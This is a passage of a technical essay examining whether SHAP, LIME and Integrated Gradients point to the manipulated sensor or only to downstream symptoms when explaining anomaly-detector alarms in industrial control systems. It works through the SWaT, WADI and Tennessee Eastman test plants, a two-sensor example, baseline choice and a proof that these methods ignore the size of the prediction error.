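# Whether SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients Find Causes or Only Correlations in Anomaly Detection

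## Sensors, detectors and what it means to find a cause

Waterworks, chemical plants and power grids run under computer control, and some of their operators also use anomaly detection, which is software that watches the plant's data for unusual behaviour. When the software is a machine-learning model, its alarm usually means only that something in the plant looks wrong. Attribution methods are meant to help identify what is wrong by assigning each of the model's inputs a share in one of its outputs. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients are three of the best known, and all three come from other areas of machine learning, such as image classification. Applied to an alarm, they produce a ranked list of the plant's sensors and actuators, and it is natural to read the top of the list as the cause. Whether the ranking supports that reading depends on how a plant behaves when one part of it goes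 wrong, on what the detector measures, and on what "cause" means.

### A controlled process and an attack on it

In a simple water system, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and two actuators, a valve on the inlet pipe and a pump on the outlet pipe, change it. A controller, which is a small industrial computer, reads the sensor and commands the actuators. It closes the valve and starts the pump when the level is high, and does the opposite when it is low. This is feedback, since the level determines the command and the command then changes the level. In a real plant, the pump feeds another tank with its own sensors and controller, so a disturbance in one place spreads to others, sometimes over hours.

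An attacker who gets into the network between these parts can do damage without touching the water. Fung, Zeng and Bauer, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (ICS stands for industrial control system), use the usual model of such an attack, in which the attacker replaces the true values of a sensor or actuator with chosen values for some period. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, did this to a small working plant by raising the reading of level sensor LIT-301 to 1100 mm for seven minutes. The controller followed its ordinary program for an overfull tank and started the pump that empties it into the next stage. The real level dropped below the low mark with the pump still running. If the attack had lasted longer, the tank would have run dry, damaging the pump.

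The false reading from LIT-301 appears in the data first. The pump, the flow through the pipe and the level in the next tank then change, each for a mechanical reason. LIT-301 is the manipulated variable, and the others are downstream variables. Attacks on actuators spread the same way, but start at the actuator. If the attacker switches off the outlet pump, the level rises and the controller reacts.

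Several works try to sort anomalies by type. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), for example, separates measurement anomalies, such as a sensor malfunction, from mechanistic anomalies, in which the process itself has changed. A false reading inside a control loop does not fit neatly into either category. It starts as a wrong number about an undisturbed tank, but the controller then acts on it and disturbs the tank.

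### How a detector raises an alarm

Most detectors for plants learn only from recordings of normal operation, because these are plentiful, while attack data are rare and, Fung and colleagues add, generalise poorly. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that a model trained this way never learns a boundary between normal operation and attack. It learns what normal operation looks like and treats everything else as a departure from it.

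The common design, which Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, set out in general form, has four steps:

1. The model takes a window of recent values of all the variables and predicts the next value of each one. (Some models instead compress the current values and try to reconstruct them.)
2. Subtracting the prediction $\hat{x}_j$ from the observed value $x_j$ gives the prediction error of variable $j$.
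3. A scoring rule turns all the errors into one number, the anomaly score. The usual rule squares and sums them: $s = \sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$.
4. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

In *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2018) built an early detector of this kind that caught the vast majority of the 36 attacks in their test data. Fung and colleagues trained neural networks that use a history of 50 time steps. Their score is the average of the squared errors, which differs from the sum only in scale, and their threshold is the 99.95th percentile of the score on normal data held back from training. On similar data, about one normal reading in 2,000 would set off an alarm.

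But normal data recorded later often differ from the training data. On recordings from the same water plant, Shi and colleagues set a threshold at the 99th percentile of a similar score on the training data, so one normal reading in a hundred should have exceeded it. With four of their five detectors, 78 to 80 percent of the normal readings in the test recording exceeded it. With the fifth, which derives explicit process models from normal operation, 1.3 percent did. An alarm is therefore evidence that the plant no longer looks the way it did in the training recording, which could be due to an attack, a fault or a harmless change in operating conditions.

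The sum in step 3 also discards the location of the problem. Raw-error ranking addresses this by listing the sensors by the size of their individual errors, without using an attribution method. Its weakness is that in most of these models, the step 1 prediction for one sensor draws on the recent values of all the others, so a false value at one sensor can spoil the prediction for a healthy one.

### Three test plants

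Most of the evidence on whether rankings find the right component comes from two small physical plants and one simulator.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). It produces five gallons a minute in six stages, from raw-water storage through chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to a final tank. In component names, LIT means a level sensor, FIT a flow meter, AIT a chemical analyser, P a pump and MV a motorised valve, and the first digit gives the stage. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes SWaT's neighbour, WADI, as a network that takes in water from the public supply and from SWaT, lifts it to two elevated reservoirs and distributes it to six consumer tanks.

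The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a separator and a recycle stream. Downs and Vogel (1993) published it in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* as a test case for control engineers. In *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali say that one of the model's strengths is that it is based on a real process.

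| | SWaT | WADI | Tennessee Eastman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 51 sensors and actuators | 123 sensors and actuators | 41 measurements, 12 valves |
| Normal data | 7 days | 14 days | simulated as needed |
| Attack data | 4 days | 2 days | one 40-hour run per manipulation |
| Manipulations tested by Fung and colleagues | 43 (24 sensor, 19 actuator) | 24 (16 sensor, 8 actuator) | 89 (56 sensor, 33 actuator) |
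| Size, in standard deviations from the normal mean | 0.06 to 36.31 | 0.5 to 91 | 2 to 5 |

For SWaT, Goh and colleagues logged the start and end of every attack, the components under attack, the substituted value and the intended effect. They then used the start and end times to label the recording by hand, second by second. The ground truth therefore covers the manipulated variable and the period of manipulation, but not which other components responded or for how long. The effects outlast the attacks. After one twelve-minute attack on the first tank, the level took nearly two hours to settle, while some other attacks were only ten minutes apart. Rows labelled "normal" can therefore contain the aftermath of an attack, and an attack can begin before the plant has recovered from the previous one.

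Sources differ on the number of attacks in the SWaT dataset. The dataset paper gives 36, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* lists 41, and Fung and colleagues test on 32, which they split into 43 manipulations because some attacks change several components at once. The number of variables also differs, since Ozbek and colleagues drop the seven of the 51 variables that never change in the recordings. Success rates from different SWaT studies may therefore be calculated from different totals.

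WADI has had similar revisions. SUTD launched 15 attacks over the two days. In 2019, it issued a new version that removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable, added a label for attack or no attack, and corrected the dates in the table of attacks.

The simulator gives much cleaner labels. Fung and colleagues shifted each sensor and actuator in turn by a fixed amount, either two standard deviations down or two, three or five up. Eleven of their 100 runs triggered a shutdown and ended early, leaving 89 in which the manipulated variable, the size of the change and the starting time are all certain. But the simulator also has built-in disturbances, and their root cause can be a variable that is not among the detector's inputs. One of them varies the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system, which is not among the original 41 measurements; Bathelt and colleagues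 had to add it as a new output. A detector given only the original measurements can pick up the effects of this disturbance, but no ranking of its inputs can include the true source.

### Three questions behind one alarm

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. Several described an alarm as the first step, followed by manual investigation, and two complained that alerts came with too little data and context to trace a root cause. An operator who asks "what caused this alarm?" could want any of three things.

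The question "Which inputs raised the score?" is about the detector. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector as a function that turns a window of readings into a number. One can always ask how that number would change if the readings were different, and the question has an answer even if the detector is bad and the plant is fine. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients address this question, each with its own formula.

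The question *Which variables are abnormal?* concerns the present state of the plant, and a correct answer may be a long list. The question is also ambiguous, because a value can be unusual in itself or unusual given the values of its causes. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) defines a "conditional outlier score" for the second sense. In the LIT-301 attack, the pump is abnormal in the first sense because it is running at an unusual time, but it is not abnormal in the second, because a running pump is expected given a reading of 1100 mm.

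Before repairing anything, an operator needs to know how the plant got into its present state, including which variable the attacker changed or which part broke first. The root cause is the variable whose own mechanism departed from normal, not one that only responded to other variables. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) notes that one anomaly in a complex system typically sets off others, so detecting anomalies is not enough. One also has to ask what would have had to be different for the event not to happen.

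Attack 10 in SWaT shows how much the answers can differ. The attackers raised the value of AIT-504, which measures the conductivity of the water leaving reverse osmosis, and the reverse-osmosis sequence shut down. When Fung and colleagues ran one of their neural networks on the recording, the prediction error at AIT-504 was too small to raise an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when the rest of the plant had reacted and the total error had grown. The answer to the third question is AIT-504 alone. The answer to the second, at the moment of the alarm, is many variables. The answer to the first depends on the network, and could easily give most of the weight to components that were only reacting. Such a list might describe the detector perfectly and still send a technician to the wrong place. Mishra and colleagues call this the "symptom-as-cause" trap and think it is common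 in statistical rankings, including those from SHAP.

### Correlation, common causes and interventions

Two variables are correlated, in the broad sense, if knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* sets out the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two events has one of three sources: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a common cause produces both.

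A small graph makes the difference visible. Let R be the level reading, P the speed of the outlet pump, F the reading of a flow meter on the outlet pipe and G the reading of a pressure gauge on the same pipe. An arrow means "is a direct cause of":

```
R ──► P ──► F
      │
      └───► G
```

A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. Here, with $a$ and $b$ as constants and $f$ as the controller's rule:

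$$R = N_R, \quad P = f(R) + N_P, \quad F = aP + N_F, \quad G = bP + N_G$$

The flow F and the pressure gauge reading G are correlated because the pump drives both. Using the gauge helps a model that only has to predict the flow, particularly if the model has no direct reading of the pump. But no arrow connects F and G, and tampering with the gauge would not change the flow.

Formally, tampering is an intervention, written do(G = g), which sets the variable G to the value g from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the procedure as replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value, leaving every other equation unchanged, and solving again. In the graph, this removes the arrows pointing into the variable, so changes travel only along the arrows leading out of it. So do(G = g) changes only G, while do(P = p)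 changes P, F and G. The attack on LIT-301 is do(R = 1100). It overrides only the equation for R. The equations for pump, flow and pressure still hold, but all three values shift.

This toy plant already has two complications. The first is that if the data did not record the pump, F and G would still move together, but nothing in the data would explain why. P would then be a latent common cause, as the cooling-water temperature can be in the Tennessee Eastman process. The second is feedback. A running pump lowers the tank level, and a lower level eventually changes R, which would put a loop in the graph. The standard solution is to index each variable by time, so that the reading now affects the pump now, which affects the reading a minute from now.

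In the vision paper *Rethinking Spatio-Temporal Anomaly Detection*, Malarkkan, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that models without causal structure cannot tell correlation from causation or explain why an anomaly arose. They want detectors for critical infrastructure to use structural causal models instead. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the premise, because a detector that uses only correlations can still have its largest error on the component under attack. One has to measure how often that happens.

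Some of the disagreement about attribution has nothing to do with data, as an example with two sensors shows. Let X be a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Y = X + N, where N has the same distribution as X and is independent of it. X affects Y, but Y does not affect X. Suppose the sensors read X = 2 and Y = 3, and a detector raises an alarm. The problem is to decide how much of the alarm to attribute to X and how much to Y.

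## How SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients rank sensors

Before anyone can explain the alarm in the two-sensor example, the detector needs a formula. Take the anomaly score

$$s(x, y) = x^2 + (y - x)^2$$

The first term is the squared error of predicting X by its mean, 0. The second is the squared error of predicting Y from X, since Y equals X apart from noise. With X = 2 and Y = 3, the score is 4 + 1 = 5. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure of how far a reading lies from the mean, allowing for the variances and correlations of the variables. The detector therefore fully accounts for the correlation between the sensors, and a strange attribution can't be the result of a detector that ignored it. (A score of 5 is only mildly unusual, as about 8 percent of normal readings exceed it, but small numbers keep the arithmetic short.)

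The score can be split between X and Y in more than one way. Assigning 4 to X and 1 to Y attributes 80 percent of the alarm to X. But the same score also equals $y^2/2 + 2(x - y/2)^2$, where the first term measures Y alone and the second measures how far X is from the value predicted from Y. At the observed reading, these terms are 4.5 and 0.5, so Y seems to account for 90 percent of the alarm. When inputs interact, dividing a score between them requires a rule, and each attribution method is such a rule.

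### LIME and LEMNA

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the ability to feed inputs to a model and read its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it for classifiers of text and images. Their idea was that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be close to linear in the neighbourhood of one input. For a sensor reading $x$ that set off an alarm, the procedure is:

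1. Make many copies of the reading and change the sensor values in each by small random amounts. (For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues instead delete words or grey out patches.)
2. Run the detector on every copy $z$ and record its score $f(z)$.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
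4. Fit a linear model $g$ that minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$. To keep the explanation short, one can allow only a few sensors to have a non-zero slope.
5. Sort the sensors by their slopes.

In the two-sensor example, changing the readings by small amounts $a$ and $b$ gives

$$s(2 + a,\; 3 + b) = 5 + 2a + 2b + a^2 + (b - a)^2$$

If the random changes are symmetric around zero, the squared terms only shift the constant of the fitted line, and both slopes are 2, so X and Y tie. But slopes depend on units, so the usual practice is to standardise the inputs first. X has a standard deviation of 1 and Y has a standard deviation of √2. A change of one standard deviation therefore moves the score by 2 for X and by 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83 for Y, so Y ranks first.

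These slopes are rates of change, and they don't add up to the score or to any other fixed total. They can also depend on the neighbourhood's width $\sigma$. The width makes no difference for this simple detector, but for a neural network whose score bends sharply, a wide neighbourhood and a narrow one can give different slopes. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, although one can measure how well the line fits. The running time depends on the model. With 5,000 copies, explaining one output of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while a large image network took about ten minutes.

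LEMNA, a variant of LIME for security applications, replaces the single linear model with a mixture of several, which can follow a curved surface more closely. It takes its slopes from the model that fits best near the input. It also adds a penalty, the fused lasso, that keeps the slopes of neighbouring features similar. This suits sequences, where a value usually matters together with the values just before and after it.

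### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's joint payoff fairly among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this to models by treating the inputs as players and the output as the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the detector knows only the readings of the sensors in the set $S$. With $M$ sensors in all, the share of sensor $i$ is

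$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the score when sensor $i$ is added to the sensors in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those sensors come before $i$ in a random order. Sensor $i$'s share is therefore the average change in the score when its reading is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the readings one at a time. The shares add up to the difference between the score with every reading known and the score with none known.

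Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that write a model's output as a sum of shares, only this formula satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input must not lose share if a change to the model raises its contribution. The proof takes $v$ as given, however. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the choice of $v$ often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. The difficulty is that a detector built for 51 inputs can't run on 50, so something has to stand in for each reading left out. There are three common ways to do this:

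- With a single baseline, a fixed value such as the sensor's normal mean replaces each left-out reading.
- Marginal Shapley values fill in left-out readings from recordings of normal operation, regardless of the readings kept, and average the resulting scores.
- Conditional Shapley values do the same, but use only normal recordings that agree with the readings kept.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional averages. Because these are hard to estimate, they approximate them with marginal averages, which is exact only if the inputs are independent. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose algorithm, uses marginal averages by default, according to Sarpong and Commey. "SHAP" can therefore refer to either of two quantities, which differ whenever sensors are correlated, as they nearly always are in a plant. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable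 AI*, argue on causal grounds that the marginal version is the right one.

The two-sensor example has only two orders, X first or Y first, so each share is the average of two changes. The values of $v$ are:

- Zero baseline. Knowing only X gives s(2, 0) = 4 + 4 = 8, and knowing only Y gives s(0, 3) = 0 + 9 = 9.
- Marginal. Knowing neither reading gives the average normal score, 1 + 1 = 2. If only X = 2 is known, Y has mean 0 and variance 2, so the expected score is 4 + (2 + 4) = 10. If only Y = 3 is known, X has mean 0 and variance 1, which gives 1 + (1 + 9) = 11.
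- Conditional. Given X = 2, Y is 2 plus noise, and the expected score is 4 + 1 = 5. Given Y = 3, X has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. Each term of the score then averages 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75, for a total of 5.5.

| How left-out readings are filled in | Neither known | Only X | Only Y | Both | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
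| Conditional | 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

In the marginal row, for example, X adds 10 − 2 = 8 if it comes first and 5 − 11 = −6 if it comes second, which averages to 1. The second value is negative because Y = 3 next to an unrelated X breaks the normal relation between the sensors and gives a very high score, which drops when the true X = 2 restores most of that relation. Unlike the conditional version, the zero baseline and the marginal version both rely on such mismatched pairs, which the plant would rarely or never produce.

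Fung and colleagues also tried two "counterfactual" methods that need less computation because they use only one position in the order. One replaces a single baseline value with the observed reading and records how much the score rises. The other replaces a single observed reading with its baseline value and records how much the score drops. With a zero baseline, the first method gives 8 for X and 9 for Y, and the second gives −4 and −3. The Shapley values, 2 for X and 3 for Y, are the averages of the two methods' results.

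With more sensors, the number of subsets explodes. SWaT's 51 variables have about 2.3 quadrillion, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs. KernelSHAP gets around this by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's:

1. Draw a sample of subsets of the sensors.
2. For each subset, fill in the other sensors from normal data, run the detector and average the scores.
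3. Fit a linear model that predicts these averages from which sensors were in the subset, giving a subset of $k$ sensors the weight $\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$.
4. Read the coefficients as the Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's weights, chosen by rule of thumb, don't produce Shapley values, whereas Kernel SHAP's weights do if the regression includes every subset. These weights favour very small and very large subsets. For 51 sensors, the 51 subsets with a single member have 13 times the total weight of all the subsets of 25. The formula gives the empty and full subsets infinite weight, so the regression must fit those two points exactly.

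With the zero baseline, the two-sensor regression minimises ½(8 − φ_X)² + ½(9 − φ_Y)² subject to φ_X + φ_Y = 5, where each one-sensor subset has weight ½. The scores 8 and 9 add up to 12 more than the required total, and subtracting 6 from each gives φ_X = 2 and φ_Y = 3, as before. If the regression uses only a sample of the subsets, the result is an estimate, and two runs on the same alarm can rank sensors with similar attributions differently.

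### Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

LIME and SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. If the detector is a neural network and its operator has full access to it, the software that trained it can also calculate the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. A saliency map uses these slopes directly. Fung and colleagues use a version that multiplies each slope by the value of its input. In the two-sensor example, the slopes at the observed reading are 2 and 2, and the products are 4 for X and 6 for Y. The products add up to 10, which is twice the score they are supposed to explain.

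Slopes have a more serious weakness, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates with a function of one input. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a saliency map assigns $x$ zero importance, even though $x$ alone raised the output. Detectors that limit their score to a fixed range can have the same problem. Once a reading is far enough from normal, the score barely changes, so all the slopes shrink towards zero in the clearest anomalies.

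Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by collecting slopes over the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. They define the Integrated Gradients share of input $i$ as

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, one calculates the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 steps as the usual range. The resulting shares satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, the change in output from baseline to input. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it provides a check on the calculation, because a sum that doesn't match means the steps are too coarse.

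In the two-sensor example with a zero baseline, the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The slope for X is 4x − 2y = 8α − 6α = 2α, and the slope for Y is 2(y − x) = 2α. Both slopes average 1 over the line. Each sensor's share is its average slope times its change from the baseline, so X gets 1 × 2 = 2 and Y gets 1 × 3 = 3, which add up to 5.

These are the same numbers that the Shapley formula gave with the same baseline. Multiplying out the score shows why: s = 2x² − 2xy + y², which at the observed reading is 8 − 12 + 9. Both methods assign each square to its own sensor and split the product equally, so X gets 8 − 6 and Y gets 9 − 6. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, prove the Shapley half of this for any number of variables. If $\omega_{jk}$ are the entries of the inverse covariance matrix and $\mu$ is the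 mean, then

$$\phi_k = (x_k - \mu_k) \sum_j (x_j - \mu_j)\,\omega_{jk}$$

For detectors of this type, the formula replaces the sum over all subsets. It can also give negative shares. A reading of X = 1 and Y = 3 also has a score of 5, but the shares are −1 for X and 6 for Y, because X = 1 makes the high value of Y less surprising than X = 0 would.

For other functions the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a zero baseline and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley formula assigns half to each input. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but they are more critical of the mixed inputs that the Shapley formula requires, which take some values from the reading and others from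 the baseline. Such inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for them may mean little. Integrated Gradients avoids the most extreme mixtures by moving all inputs together, although its intermediate points may also be unrealistic.

For the two-sensor alarm, standardised LIME slopes, saliency, Integrated Gradients and all three forms of Shapley value give scores that differ in size and total, but all rank Y first. An operator who follows this ranking would inspect Y first.

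### Fitting the methods to a plant's detector

Attribution methods explain a single number, such as an image classifier's probability of "cat". A plant's detector produces a prediction for each sensor as well as a total error, so anyone applying these methods must choose which number to explain. Fung and colleagues explain the total error when they use saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and related methods. Existing implementations of LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are designed for models with a single output, so for these the researchers follow earlier work on plant detectors and explain only the output for the sensor with the largest prediction error. If that sensor is a flow meter, these methods rank the inputs by their effect on the flow meter's output, and the other sensors' errors do not affect the ranking. Any difference between the results of SHAP and saliency maps in such a test therefore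 reflects the quantity explained as well as the formula.

The user must also choose a baseline. For images, this is usually a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input for which the model's output is near zero, which for an anomaly score means a normal state of the plant. Fung and colleagues use the average normal value of each variable. This is simple, but the plant may never be in that average state. For example, a valve recorded as 0 when closed and 1 when open might average 0.6.

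The baseline can also decide the ranking. Suppose that, in the two-sensor example, somebody picks a baseline from the normal recordings and happens on X = 0, Y = 1. Its score is 1, which is unremarkable. Integrated Gradients then assigns 0 to X and 4 to Y. The equally ordinary baseline X = 0, Y = −1 also has a score of 1, but now X gets 4 and Y gets 0:

| Baseline (X, Y) | Baseline score | Share of X | Share of Y |
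|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Every row has the same detector and alarm, and its shares satisfy completeness, but each row divides up the change from a different starting point. Expected gradients, a variant that Fung and colleagues also test, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from normal data. In the two-sensor example, this gives X a share of 1 and Y a share of 2, the same as marginal SHAP. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary draw, but Fung and colleagues suspect that neither a single baseline nor a sample of them represents a plant's normal behaviour well.

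A detector for SWaT that reads 50 time steps of 51 variables has 2,550 inputs. An attribution method gives each input a share of the anomaly score, but an operator needs one number per sensor. The simplest solution is to add up each sensor's 50 shares. This preserves completeness but lets positive and negative shares cancel, so a sensor that raises the score by 3 at one time step and lowers it by 3 at the next would get a total of zero. Adding absolute values avoids this, but the total no longer matches the score. With Shapley values, one can also treat each sensor's whole window as a single player, which reduces the number of players from 2,550 to 51.

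Fung and colleagues calculate gradients only with respect to this window of past readings, so the gradients measure how past values affect the error, not how the current reading does. The last step, after the sums, is to sort the sensors from the highest share to the lowest.

### An early comparison on two real faults

Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, build their method around the choice of baseline. They intended it for technicians who look after thousands of networked devices and need to know what is wrong with one of them. Drawing on psychological research, they argue that people understand an explanation best as a contrast, so the technician should see the anomalous reading next to a similar normal one.

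Sipple and Youssef first collect the training readings that the detector rates as most normal. Many devices have several normal modes, such as heating and cooling, and a random sample could miss the rarer ones, so they group the normal readings into clusters and take a few from each. When an alarm comes, they pick the normal reading nearest to the anomaly and run Integrated Gradients from that reading to the anomaly.

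In the two-sensor example, this rule would choose the baseline (0, 1) over (0, −1), because (0, 1) is closer to (2, 3). Sipple and Youssef prove that two baselines close to each other, with equal scores and equal distances from the anomaly, give nearly the same shares. The proof doesn't cover baselines from different modes. They show a case where two such baselines, equally far from the anomaly, each give the full attribution to a different variable, and they accept both answers as valid.

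Sipple and Youssef knew of no standard dataset for this test, so they created two labelled ones. The first has 406 anomalous readings of 12 measurements from a ventilation unit in an office building. The unit's temperature sensor failed intermittently, which drove the airflow far above its target and kept the hot-water valve fully open. The second has 448 anomalous readings of 16 measurements from a small aircraft whose fuel pump partly failed in flight, raising the fuel pressure to as much as 120 psi (50 to 80 psi is normal). Technicians marked the measurements that mattered for diagnosing each fault, and Sipple and Youssef divided a total share of 1 equally among them. An attribution's error is its average absolute difference from these target shares across all the measurements.

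| Average error | Integrated Gradients, nearest normal baseline | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| Ventilation unit | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |

Integrated Gradients did best on both, by a statistically significant margin. Sipple and Youssef suggest that LIME is weaker because it uses only the area right around the anomaly, where the slopes can be tiny and noisy, while Integrated Gradients covers the whole path from the anomaly back to a normal point.

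These percentages make the methods look more accurate than they are, because the error is averaged over many measurements that should have a share of zero. Giving every measurement a share of zero would produce an error of 1/16, or 6.25 percent, on the aircraft and 8.3 percent on the ventilation unit. Integrated Gradients does only slightly better on both. If its shares add up to about 1, as completeness implies when the detector's output goes from fully normal to fully anomalous, an error of 6.0 percent means that at least half of the blame went to the right measurements and up to half went elsewhere. LIME's error of 12.8 percent on the aircraft exceeds 12.5 percent, the most that positive shares adding up to 1 could produce. Probably nobody rescaled its slopes to that total, in which case part of its error comes from their scale and not from how LIME ranked the measurements.

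The comparison's setup also gave Integrated Gradients an advantage, because it was the only method that started from the nearest normal reading, although SHAP can be given a chosen baseline too. The 854 readings come from only two faults on two machines. Which method performs best may depend heavily on the model and the measure. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) compared the same three methods with DeepLIFT on a classifier of network alerts, and DeepLIFT performed best.

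The labels mark measurements that help a technician diagnose a fault, and these can include symptoms. On the ventilation unit, for example, the excessive airflow is a useful clue, but the technician needs to replace the temperature sensor. Sipple and Youssef say explicitly that the algorithm supplies the symptoms and the expert works out the root cause from them.

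## Explaining a prediction versus explaining its error

Sipple and Youssef applied all three methods to a detector whose output measures how normal a reading looks. Many industrial models instead predict one measured quantity from others, and someone compares the prediction with the measured value. An energy model for a building, for example, predicts the power consumption $y$ from inputs $x$ such as the temperature and the time of day. If the model predicts 50 kilowatts and the meter reads 90, the operator wants to know what accounts for the 40-kilowatt gap, but attribution software normally explains the prediction of 50 kilowatts.

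Idé and Abe (2023) prove in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the inputs the same scores whether they explain the prediction $f(x)$ or its error $f(x) - y$. These methods are "deviation-agnostic", meaning that the scores are the same whether the measured $y$ was normal or highly anomalous.

The proof is short. Let $F(x, y) = f(x) - y$. Since $y$ doesn't depend on the inputs,

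$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Subtracting a constant $y$ from the prediction doesn't change its derivatives with respect to the inputs. Integrated Gradients uses only these derivatives and the distance from the baseline, so its attributions stay the same. Shapley values also stay the same, because the subtraction shifts every $v(S)$ equally and leaves the difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ unchanged. LIME fits a line, and subtracting a constant from all the points changes the line's intercept but not its slope.

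In the two-sensor example, the best prediction of Y from X is $f(X) = X$. With X = 2 and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives X a share of 2 whether Y is 3 (the observed value), 2 (which makes the prediction perfect) or 50. Counting Y as an input doesn't help, because X still gets 2 and Y gets −Y.

### What the three methods have in common

Idé and Abe also show that the methods are close relatives. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance of input $i$ from its baseline, and let angle brackets denote an average over baselines drawn from normal data. Both Shapley values and expected Integrated Gradients then start with the same terms:

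$$\langle\Delta_i\rangle \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \langle\Delta_i\Delta_k\rangle \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_k}$$

The factor ½ appears in the Shapley formula because any other input $k$ is still missing in half of the random orders when $i$ joins. In Integrated Gradients, it comes from averaging along the straight line. This result concerns marginal Shapley values, because the formula in the proof fills in missing inputs without regard to the ones kept.

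Integrated Gradients and the Shapley formula give the same attributions if $f$ has no terms above the second order, so both gave 1 and 2 for the quadratic score of the two-sensor detector. They can differ when $f$ has higher-order terms. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$, with a zero baseline and an input of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, while the Shapley formula gives 1/2 to each.

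LIME is related to both. As the baseline approaches the reading, the derivative of an input's Integrated Gradients share with respect to that input approaches the local slope of $f$. LIME estimates the same slope when its neighbourhood is very small and it has no penalty for using many inputs.

### Which detectors the theorem covers

The theorem is about a signed error, $f(x) - y$, where $y$ is not an input. Most plant detectors sum squared errors, so it's worth checking how much of the result still holds for them.

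With one squared error, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big(f(x) - y\big)^2 = 2\,\big(f(x) - y\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

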